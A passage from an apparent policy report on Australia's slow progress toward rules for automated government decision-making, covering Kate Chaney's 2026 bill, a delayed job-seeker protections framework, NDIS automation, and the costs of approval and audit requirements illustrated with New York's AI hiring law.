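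Progress on the framework has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports that a public consultation drew 20 short survey responses and more than 40 submissions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General was assigned in July 2026 to lead work on rules for federal agencies. The government had still not introduced its own bill when Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced one on 7 September.

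Chaney's bill would generally prohibit agencies from automating decisions that require discretion. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating other significant decisions, explain the results to the people affected and let staff override high-risk tools. The bill would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit systems. In late November it was still before the House of Representatives. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) recorded no further stage after the second reading began, on the day the bill was introduced.

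The bill will probably fail, because the government is unlikely to support it. According to an article on Kate Chaney's website (2026), a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said that consultations on the government's own framework were continuing. Australia still has no general law of the kind the royal commission recommended more than three years ago.

Waiting for a general law has also delayed rules to protect job seekers. The amendment that changed "must" to "may" also required the head of the employment department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, bias and transparency for job seekers who use online services. The department drafted the framework but delayed issuing it so that it would match the government's broader plans. More than three years after parliament imposed the duty, the department had still not issued it. In August 2025 the department accepted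 all of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including the one to issue the framework, according to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

Automation is spreading to disability support. A government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme passed a vote in August 2026 (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). Before the vote, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a warning that the bill removed many of the protections that apply when a person makes the decision.

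### What these arrangements cost

Prior approval takes time, and the delay does harm if the new tool is better than the current one. In the earlier example of an agency that checks every case, the old tool left 50 wrong decisions in 10,000 cases and the new one left 10. If the agency handles 10,000 cases a year, a year's delay means 40 more people get a wrong decision. But if it adopts the new tool at once and stops checking, 100 wrong decisions remain. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on whether the review makes the agency keep its checks.

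A law can also produce paperwork that has no effect. In New York, employers paid for audits that the city barely examined and applicants struggled to find. The same could happen with Green's reports and Canada's questionnaires if nobody outside the agency tests the answers. An agency could limit the paperwork by requiring a short assessment for a tool that sorts mail and a full one for a tool that can stop someone's income.

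Some organisations may give up a useful tool to avoid the rules on using it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city had not yet penalised anyone. Avoiding a tool protects applicants only if the people who replace it choose more fairly. This is hard to check because the law does not require employers to audit human recruiters.
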